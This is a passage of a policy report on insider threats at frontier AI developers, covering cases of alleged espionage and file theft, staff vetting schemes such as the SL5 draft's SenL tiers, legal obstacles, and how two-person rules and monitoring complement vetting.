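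Prosecutors said in a November 23 filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, sorted by date and renamed by subject. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they also said that he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet. If the September dates are right, he was recording without OpenAI noticing weeks before anyone put the device behind the television.

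His motive is the most disputed part of the case. Prosecutors quote messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They say Alfozan agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. The messages are evidence of a job offer, but they do not show that anyone asked him for recordings. IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* noted in October that authorities had not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government took part.

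One of Alfozan's lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the charge was not trade secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. The grand jury's October 27 indictment also charged only interception, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that a defense motion in November said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the trade secret or foreign agent theories. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. Both sides were arguing about bail, so each had a reason to present the evidence selectively. The camera footage and the bag link Alfozan to the recorders much more firmly than any public evidence links the recorders to Saudi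 Arabia.

A magistrate judge allowed the engineer's release on November 24 on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked for a judge to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was set for December 3.

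OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, a report by the Israeli news outlet Kikar HaShabbat.

### Files taken to a new employer

AI researchers change employers often, and some companies say that departing staff took confidential information with them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its engineers in August 2025 after he accepted a job at OpenAI. Its complaint says that he helped develop its Grok models, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system days before he resigned, and tried to hide the copying by renaming files and deleting his browsing history. He had also sold about $7 million of company stock. xAI says it discovered the copying more than two weeks later, when it reviewed its security software logs.

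A federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to revise it. A complaint gives one side's account, and Musk was already fighting OpenAI in court over other matters, so these allegations warrant more caution than the evidence a jury heard against Ding.

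Apple and OpenAI are also in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. The number of such suits may not reflect how often staff take files, because a company can settle quietly with a former employee or decide that a public fight would do more harm than the loss.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a criminal case in San Jose against three engineers. They are accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, sending confidential data to places that included Iran, and obstructing justice. The alleged secrets mostly concerned computer processors, not AI models. Prosecutors also say that one of the three photographed another's work screen, which matters for any company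 that relies on software to detect theft because a photograph does not appear in a log of file transfers.

### What ordinary staff could see

Ding took material that his job gave him access to. A Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by NDTV, suggests that staff at OpenAI had wide access to company information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, and five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and on Slack, its internal chat system. The code's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

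Some OpenAI employees had been warning managers and the board about security risks since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an internal memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

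OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defenses against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents and now reviews its tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August.

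The two accounts are mostly consistent. Reuters' sources did not claim that ordinary staff could copy the weights, and OpenAI did not deny that its code store was widely readable. They disagree about how much that access to the code matters. Ding's case is a reason to side with the sources, since he took only documentation and a jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets. However, the sources are anonymous, and some left, or may have left, unhappy with the company's priorities. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how strict the controls on the separate stores are.

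When staff have wide access, so does anyone who takes over a staff account. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into ChatGPT accounts that belonged to OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. They reported the problem, and OpenAI thanked them. A system that checks only the login cannot distinguish such an intruder from the employee, and no background check on the employee would help.

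### Why the lack of a weights theft proves little

The closest public cases involve people outside the developer who had permission to use a model. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week. When a Mistral model leaked in early 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leakers were probably insiders under CISA's broad definition, but neither is known to have worked for the company that trained the model.

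The absence of known thefts makes a high rate of theft unlikely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 people across the leading companies had access to frontier weights for three years, or 6,000 person-years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in any year, the chance of no theft would be 0.999^6000, or about 0.2%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of no theft would be about 55%, although the industry could still expect one theft every five years on average.

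That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public, which is unlikely. If only one in five did, even the higher rate would produce a clean public record about 30% of the time. Google took nineteen months to find Ding's uploads, and the indictment came about two months later, so a theft from 2025 could still be undiscovered or under seal. AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet about thefts, especially those now preparing to sell shares. When an outsider hacked into OpenAI's internal chat in 2023 and took details about its technology, the company told its staff and board but not the public, and the news came out more than a year later.

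A buyer of stolen weights would also keep quiet. A state that had them could run the model on its own computers for years without anyone noticing, whereas an attack with a stolen pathogen would cause an outbreak that doctors would see.

The clean record may also reflect how well the controls worked. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the weights were harder to reach than the documents and conversations that insiders sought. Or perhaps Ding had no use for weights, because he wanted to build a computing platform and needed designs for one.

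### How the motives compare with those in pathogen laboratories

In its case against Ivins, the government pointed to a threatened vaccine program, old resentments and mental health problems. The motives in the AI cases look more commercial. Ding wanted to run a company, and the xAI engineer was allegedly leaving for a competitor. Alfozan's motive is unknown, but he was weighing a job offer. No prosecutor or plaintiff has accused any of them of wanting to hurt people with what they took. None of the public accounts mentions a grudge like those behind most of the computer sabotage in the 2005 Secret Service study.

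The market for AI engineers' knowledge probably explains part of this difference. A flask of anthrax is of no use to a scientist's next employer, but a company that hires an AI engineer is paying for what he learned in his last job, and files can make that knowledge more exact. An engineer can therefore go from a legitimate job change to theft without planning to harm anyone, so he is hard to spot by asking about hostility or mental illness. Debt would also be a poor warning sign because salaries are so high.

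Employees may later leak model weights for ideological reasons, such as a belief that everyone should have powerful models or that their company has become dangerous. Prosecutors and corporate lawyers would probably have treated such a leak as a major case, but the record so far is too short to say that such employees are rare.

The opportunities at pathogen laboratories and AI companies also differ. Entering Fort Detrick's containment laboratories took time and left a record, but Ding copied files at his desk during ordinary working days for almost a year. A pathogen laboratory also has a list of named people who may open the freezer, whereas according to Reuters' sources, access to OpenAI's code gave access to much of its technical detail.

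The clearest case of a recruited insider in Silicon Valley is Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics, and prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. AI companies employ people with access to far more valuable secrets, and OpenAI trains its staff to expect similar recruitment attempts. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee.

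### Which checks could have caught them

Ding and Alfozan would probably both have passed the FBI's check on people who handle pathogens. Neither had a publicly known criminal record, both were permanent residents, and the ban on certain nationalities does not cover China or Saudi Arabia. More thorough vetting at hiring would not have found Ding's start-ups, because he joined Google about three years before the first upload.

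Ding left several warning signs while he was employed. Someone used his badge to open doors in California while he was in China, and comparing badge scans with his login locations or travel bookings might have exposed that. Requiring a colleague's approval for large uploads to personal accounts might have stopped the copying, though he uploaded the material in pieces that looked like ordinary documents. The easiest fix was to search his past uploads when Google questioned him about one set of files in December 2023. Had investigators done so that week, they would have found the whole theft before he resigned and would not have needed to trust his signed statement.

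Much about the Alfozan case depends on the evidence at trial. If he was in touch with the Saudi royal before OpenAI hired him, a question about foreign contacts might have revealed it, provided he answered honestly. A duty to report approaches from foreign officials would have covered the later messages. Either rule would also produce many reports about harmless relatives and old friends. The searches for executive meeting rooms were a more specific sign, but many staff look up rooms, and an alert on those searches alone would mostly flag people trying to book one. Locking the conference room to everyone except those with business there would have required no judgment about him. Staff found the recorder behind the television within about two days of its installation, so regular sweeps could have caught any earlier devices.

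xAI already had the right tool. By its own account, its software logged the engineer's copying as it happened, days before he resigned. The Army's door records captured Ivins's long nights in the same way, and in both cases nobody looked until later. A company could have someone read the logs of every employee who resigns or sells a large block of stock, ideally on the same day. In xAI's case even that might have been a few days late, because the engineer allegedly copied the files before he gave notice.

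## How could an AI developer vet the people who can reach model weights?

AI developers have begun hiring people to read the kind of logs that xAI checked too late, but they have published much less about how they vet employees who can reach the weights. The most detailed vetting plan comes from a nonprofit task force, whose members doubt that a private employer can carry it out well enough without the government's help.

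### What developers promise and what they do

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, and to set up insider threat detection programs. The commitments do not mention background checks. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these companies founded, also recommends detection programs.

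In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request more access. These people could most easily take the weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. They also agree to train staff to recognize and report insider threats. Developers sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security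 chapter, and Meta refused. The code does not define a background check or list disqualifying results, so a commercial search of criminal records would probably satisfy it. A signatory may also substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

AI companies have recruited more insider threat investigators. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring data, counted 33 recruitments for insider threat work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22 in a year. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, reports these figures and a former Secret Service agent's remark that the two companies still cannot find enough people. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

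OpenAI's main opening was for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 the company had wanted three years' experience for a similar job. A cleared investigator can receive classified warnings if an agency chooses to share them. OpenAI can't obtain a clearance for an applicant on its own. According to a separate RAND report on federal vetting, a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties.

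The advertised work is mostly detection: searching logs, examining devices, interviewing people and checking suppliers. Huxiu also reports that security teams at these companies have no veto. An investigator who finds a serious problem in a candidate's past may therefore have to persuade an eager manager not to hire the candidate.

### The five security levels

RAND's levels describe the attackers that a developer's defenses could probably stop. The last column gives the rough size of the operation RAND assumed.

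| Level | Attackers | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

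Insiders are also a threat at the higher security levels, where they are harder to stop. A disgruntled engineer acting alone has only his own access and skill, but at SL5 an engineer working for a state could also have specialists to tell him what to copy, money to pay his debts, and people to pose as his former employers on the phone.

In a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing security level 2 (SL2) and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since no company publishes its level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, developers will not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

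### The SenL tiers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft from the task force, which began work in March 2025 and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from frontier developers helped to write it. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the draft notes that this does not imply endorsement.

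A company would assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), based on the position's access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure, and review the assignments every year. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. A separate framework document defines them in full.

| Tier | Vetting | What the person agrees to |
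|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and with references | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person approval rules |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

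An AI developer could use a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the questionnaire for US security clearances. The government's SF-86 asks about past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. The developer would check the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully consult, but it could not search police or intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, whereas someone who lied on the private one would usually lose no more than a job.

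Rescreening every 13 to 18 months is much more frequent than the FBI's three-year cycle for select agents. But the interval hardly varies with risk, since weight custodians are rescreened only five months sooner than sales staff. A move to a higher tier or a warning from monitoring also triggers rescreening.

The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company uses "compensating controls", and leaves the details to the framework document. A company might, for example, let a new engineer work only on systems that have no route to the weights, or only beside a cleared colleague. The select agent rules allow no provisional access to the agent. An AI developer could copy that rule for its custodians with little disruption, since an engineer awaiting approval has plenty of other work to do.

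The draft's rule on guarded rooms could make the top tier much larger than its description suggests. Every system with network access to protected models must be inside one of these rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones. Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Researchers would also develop and train models on that network, so a company would have to escort most of its researchers all day or give them SenL-5, the clearance meant for custodians. The next version should separate permission to work in a Red Zone from permission to handle the weights.

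The company also vets its own people, using a SenL-5 approval in place of a government clearance, and its chief security officer or site manager certifies the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certified rooms give real assurance. That doubt applies at least as much to people, because a company has a stronger motive to approve a star researcher than to certify a substandard room.

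### Can private vetting suffice against states?

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private version of a clearance, but they also say private vetting is "inherently limited". Companies may need classified contracts, government information or a new law to go further.

A background check can miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. The company caught him when he began loading malicious software onto his work laptop.

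In-person interviews and calls to independently verified references, as for SenL-4 and SenL-5, would make that trick much harder. They would do less against a real graduate with real references who has agreed to work for a state. A private investigator would have little chance of discovering that agreement, though an intelligence agency might already know about it.

Government vetting can fail too, as Ames and Montes both held clearances and passed polygraphs. Government help would therefore mostly add the chance of matching a name to a case that an agency already has. It would not reveal an employee whom nobody suspects, or one whom a state recruits after the screening. This is why the draft also relies on two-person approval for operations on the weights. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, available in an unofficial copy, appears to be a later version of the draft. It describes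 a formal government partnership as the stronger route and the SenL scheme as the route for companies acting alone.

The draft also leaves open how to apply an equivalent standard of screening to people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, and how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

### Vetting by foreign contacts

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, proposed a simpler scheme based on export law. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Aerospace and chip companies have dealt with this rule for decades through written plans that specify who may see which technology.

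Under the proposal, most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The article takes the criteria for this review from arms export rules. They cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

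The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo a review like the one for a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for clearance decisions, covers thirteen areas, including foreign influence, finances, alcohol and personal conduct. For each area, it lists facts that weigh against a person and facts that can offset them, so an old debt need not count for much if the person has repaid it.

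Federal agencies likewise choose the depth of a background investigation partly by how much damage someone in the position could do, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal guide to personnel vetting.

Reviewing foreign contacts is better than reviewing nationality. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees and recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Nationality is also weak evidence, because nearly all of the many foreign nationals at AI developers are harmless. Foreign contacts have a similar problem, since people who grew up abroad usually have relatives and friends there. Companies would learn more from hidden contacts than from disclosed ones.

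The scheme's main weakness is that it starts from export law, which does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents and Montes was an American citizen, so a review limited to "foreign persons" in the legal sense would have skipped all three. Developers should apply the article's three depths of vetting to everyone with the relevant access, regardless of citizenship.

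### The obstacle in California law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates outside firms that report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. An employer that wants such a report must first tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report.

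If a developer hires a firm to look into a candidate's foreign ties, the candidate is allowed to read what the firm finds, such as that his business partner probably works for an intelligence service. If he is a spy, he learns what investigators know about him and perhaps how they found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from making such checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

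The right to a copy of the report also protects innocent people. Firms confuse people who share a name, and a candidate who never sees the report cannot point out that it lists someone else's business partner. This matters most for people with common names and foreign histories, whom such checks would also flag most often.

The disclosure and copy rules are a real obstacle, but a narrower one than Lyons's testimony suggests. They do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. They also concern outside firms, so a company's own investigators can interview a candidate and call references without producing such a report. That may be one advantage of hiring former intelligence officers. However, an employer that collects public records itself generally has to share them with the person, and California's privacy act lets employees ask to see much of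 the personal data a company holds about them. An employer that breaks the reporting law can owe the person $10,000 or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

Other laws limit how a company can vet applicants. California employers generally may not ask applicants about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, so a Private SF-86 there would have to drop a question from the government's form. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests, although Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend the tests.

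The Just Security article suggests that Congress override the state disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. That would be reasonable only if the people in those jobs had another way to challenge a mistake.

### What NSPM-11 promised

On June 5, 2026, President Trump directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, along with shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and technical support.

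Some of these agencies have relevant experience. A Pentagon agency conducts most federal background investigations, and the Energy Department runs a reliability program for nuclear workers. The FBI director received the memorandum, but the FBI has no part in this task.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3. As of early December, no public account described an agency helping an AI developer vet its staff. On October 5, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA, which publishes the government's insider threat guidance, had no visible role in the federal task force on AI security.

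Agencies did act on other parts of their work with AI companies. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA took a leading role in a voluntary program for testing models. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (ExecutiveBiz, 2026) reports that the NSA planned a new AI center from October, and that the CIA opened a corporate partnerships office, which has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. When officials met the signers of the September White House accord in December, they set dates for hiring auditors, convening board committees and introducing controls on models, but *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters) does not mention vetting employees.

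Agencies may be helping quietly, since they rarely publicize counterintelligence work. Or they may have decided to leave vetting out, which the words "may include" allow. Either way, a developer cannot plan on help that no agency has publicly offered.

### A yes or a no from the government

The select agent program offers a model for government help with vetting. The FBI does the searching, and the laboratory learns only whether the person may have access. An AI developer could submit the names of the people who can reach its weights in the same way. The government would not have to share its secrets, the employer would hold no sensitive report that a candidate could demand, and a person refused access at one company could not simply get it at another.

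Two existing checks come close to this kind of vetting. Port workers in the United States need a card from the Transportation Security Administration, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The employer sees only whether the worker has a valid card. For some foreign nationals in technology jobs, the employer must apply to the Commerce Department for an export license and send a résumé, as Just Security describes. The department decides each case individually, but the process does not cover citizens or permanent residents.

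A mandatory background check would need an act of Congress. A presidential memorandum can direct agencies but cannot oblige a company to submit names, and the FBI generally needs legal authority to search criminal records for a private employer. The act would also have to define which models count. The government can maintain a list of some sixty pathogens, but a list of models would go out of date within months, so Congress would need a test based on capability and an agency to apply it. To define who must be checked, the phrase "the ability to gain possession" from the select agent rules would work well. It would cover an engineer who runs the login system and could give himself access to the weights.

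Congress would also have to choose how to enforce the check. Another RAND report, on security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, outlines several approaches for AI. If the government enforced standards on all high-risk developers, the check could apply to all of them. If it only required authorization to sell to federal agencies, a company could avoid the check by giving up federal customers. An industry consortium could certify companies but could not search government files.

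Vetting AI staff would require different databases from those the biology program uses, because that program's automatic bars would probably have stopped neither Ding nor Alfozan. For AI staff, the important question is whether an agency already suspects someone of working for a foreign power. The FBI would need to search its own counterintelligence files and ask the CIA and the NSA. It would still know little about someone who moved to the United States last year, unless an allied government shared its information.

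Refusing to clear a spy could alert him. While the FBI was secretly investigating Ivins, it did not want him to lose his access, and it could face the same choice with an AI engineer. It might let the company receive an approval while it watches him. An approval would then mean either that the government knows nothing against the person or that it is investigating him. Agencies could reduce the problem by randomly delaying ordinary applications, so that a suspect who waits three months learns nothing from the delay. But this would also hold up harmless people.

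Appeals would matter more than they do in biology, because a person refused access would often face secret evidence. The select agent program's written appeal, which the health department decides itself, would be too weak. A better model is the clearance system for defense contractors, in which the government usually gives its reasons in writing and the person can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Congress would need to write such a hearing into the law. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside review board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have been reluctant to do so since. When the evidence is classified, a lawyer with a clearance could see it on the person's behalf. The law should also require the employer to offer other work during the appeal where it can.

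An independent hearing would also limit political abuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models at short notice, and the company had to cut off some of its own staff. An administration with the power to approve individual employees could pressure a company by rejecting its best engineers or delaying decisions.

The number of people to check is manageable. If six companies each submitted 250 names, the government would have 1,500 people to check, about a sixth of the number it has approved for access to select agents. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that includes personnel security, which could pay for the checks. The checks would be worthwhile, but they should not replace the employer's interviews, because a government agency with no file on a candidate cannot notice that the candidate's story has changed.

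### Sorting a company of 3,000

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented AI developer with 3,000 employees, adopts the SenL tiers. About 400 people can read the weights, but according to its logs only 60 needed to in the past year, so it removes the other 340 people's access before vetting anyone. It then sorts positions by the most damage a person in each could do. The work assigned to SenL-2, SenL-3 and SenL-4 here is illustrative.

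| Tier | People | Typical positions | Depth of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 1,500 | Sales, support, finance, recruiting | Disclosure form, list search |
| SenL-2 | 750 | Engineers who build products on released models | Disclosure form, list search |
| SenL-3 | 500 | Researchers who query unreleased models | Also a review of foreign contacts |
| SenL-4 | 190 | Engineers who run training jobs; staff who test for dangerous capabilities | Also interviews with the person and references |
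| SenL-5 | 60 | People who can copy the weights, or approve or enable someone else to do so | Clearance-style review, and the government check if it existed |

Seniority has little effect on a person's tier. The chief executive is in SenL-3 because he tries out unreleased models but never needs their weight files. A junior administrator of the login system is in SenL-5. The contractor who replaces failed drives in the data center isn't in a tier that allows him in alone, so a custodian goes with him.

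The following estimate assumes that a review with interviews takes 25 hours of an investigator's time and that a form and list search takes 3. It also assumes that SenL-4 staff repeat the process every 14 months and everyone below them every 18. Vetting SenL-4 and SenL-5 staff then takes about 5,500 hours a year, and vetting the 2,750 people in the lower tiers takes about the same. At 1,800 working hours a year, Larkfield needs about six investigators, half of them for people who never work with the weights. If it limited SenL-1 and SenL-2 to an automated list search, as the Just Security scheme would, it could save about two and a half investigators or assign them to the custodians.

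The Red Zone rule would disrupt this plan. If all 690 people in SenL-3 and SenL-4 had to work in the guarded rooms without escorts, SenL-5 would grow from 60 people to 750. Vetting that tier alone would take almost ten investigators, and the company would have a much larger group to worry about.

Larkfield's hardest decision is about Jun, an engineer in SenL-4 whom it wants to make a custodian. He was born in Chengdu and is a US permanent resident. On his form he lists his parents, who still live in Chengdu, and a university friend who works at a Chinese AI company and exchanges messages with him every month. An investigator interviews him and three references and finds no omissions.

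His honesty counts in his favor, but someone could still threaten his parents. Rejecting him would penalize him for where his family lives and encourage his colleagues to leave relatives off their forms. Larkfield approves him, requires a second custodian to approve anything he does with the weights, and gives him a confidential number to call if anyone approaches his family. Larkfield cannot find out whether the friend reports to an intelligence service. A government check might reveal this if an American agency already knew.

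## What do monitoring and two-person rules add to vetting?

Larkfield requires a second custodian to approve anything Jun does with the weights. This rule works whether he is loyal, disloyal or under threat, because it limits what he can do. Activity monitoring, short access lists and caps on outgoing data work the same way. They also help when an intruder takes over an honest employee's account.

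Thiergart and colleagues rely heavily on such limits in the SL5 draft standard, partly to make up for the weakness of private vetting.

### Short access lists, and logs that someone reads

A company can keep an access list short only if the people left off it can still do their jobs. The draft proposes keeping the weights of the most capable models in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. The enclave also contains the computers that train, adjust and run the models, and the tools for studying how the models work internally. Other staff send questions from outside and get answers back.

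Only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. An engineer who wanted to copy the weights would first have to get a copying program through testing and signing.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, reports that Anthropic described a similar list of permitted programs in a risk report that February. It adds that developers keep internal versions of their models, including some without safeguards that staff use in testing. These versions need access lists as short as the main model's, since a thief might prefer them. The lists should cover contractors too. In April 2026, according to the post, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor.

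Under the draft, monitoring increases with a person's SenL tier. Ordinary staff face periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while custodians face intensive monitoring of their work on the weight systems. Specialists in computer security, personnel security, law, human resources and physical security run the program, and the company can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. The draft builds on a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its notes, NIST calls personnel records especially important to such a team because conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime, but it also warns of serious privacy concerns.

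Monitoring can avoid many of the false positives that make screening so difficult. Many harmless people have debts or relatives abroad, but very few have an honest reason to copy weights out of the enclave. Suppose custodians do this 50 times a year, each time with a written request. If the log contains a 51st copy without a request, an investigator can ask about it that afternoon. An alert for unusual working hours would be much less useful, because engineers often work at night.

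Someone also has to read the logs in time. The Department of Defense requires its select agent laboratories to record the name of each person who enters, any escort, and the date and time, and to review these records monthly. A monthly review would have shown Ivins's long nights in September 2001 only after someone had mailed the first letters. The laboratories must also record who removes an agent from long-term storage, when, and what became of it. But they have to record volumes only for toxins, so the records would not show that a few drops of a bacterial culture were missing.

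### Two approvals, and two people in the room

The draft requires two authorized people to approve certain sensitive commands. Each company chooses which commands this covers, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian for any operation on weights.

Suppose Jun needs to send a copy of the weights to another Larkfield building. He files a request that names the file, the destination and the reason. The system picks another custodian, who checks that the destination belongs to Larkfield and that the transfer is on the work schedule. The system releases the file only after she approves.

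A company can enforce a two-person rule in two ways, according to the draft. It can split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone, or it can use software that refuses to run a command until two people have approved it. The split key is harder to get around, because an administrator might be able to change the software's settings. A company that relies on software should also require two people to approve any change to those settings.

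Senior managers are another weak point. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, warn that executives often have the authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. If the chief executive can waive the two-person rule, he or she is effectively exempt from it. Larkfield could ban such waivers or require the board to approve each one.

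The draft's other two-person rule applies inside the guarded Red Zones. Their entrances have two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in or use a borrowed card. A second person in the room can notice actions that software can't detect, such as someone photographing a screen or removing a drive.

The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones. This makes it harder to carry information out, but as written the ban seems to include the company's own security cameras. If the two people in the room were working together, there would then be no recording of what they did. A wired camera that stores its footage inside the Red Zone would add little risk, and the next draft should allow it.

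### Why the pool should be small

The two-person rule fails if two disloyal people can approve each other's requests. How likely this is depends on how many people may give approval.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 person in 1,000 is disloyal and that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. The chance that a pool of n people contains at least one disloyal person is 1 − 0.999^n. The chance that it contains at least two is that figure minus the chance of exactly one, which is n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1).

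| People in the pool | Chance of at least one disloyal person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 0.17% |
| 750 | 53% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring two people instead of one reduces the risk about a hundredfold with 20 custodians, but by only a little more than half with 1,000. On these assumptions, a company that let any one of 20 custodians act alone would be safer than one that required any two of 1,000 to act together.

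When the pool is small, doubling it doubles the chance of one disloyal member but quadruples the chance of two. Doubling the share of disloyal people has the same effect, so vetting and the two-person rule strengthen each other. If vetting kept out half of the disloyal applicants, the chance of two in the pool would fall by three quarters. Halving the pool would have the same effect, and the company could be sure it had halved the pool, whereas nobody knows how many disloyal applicants vetting keeps out.

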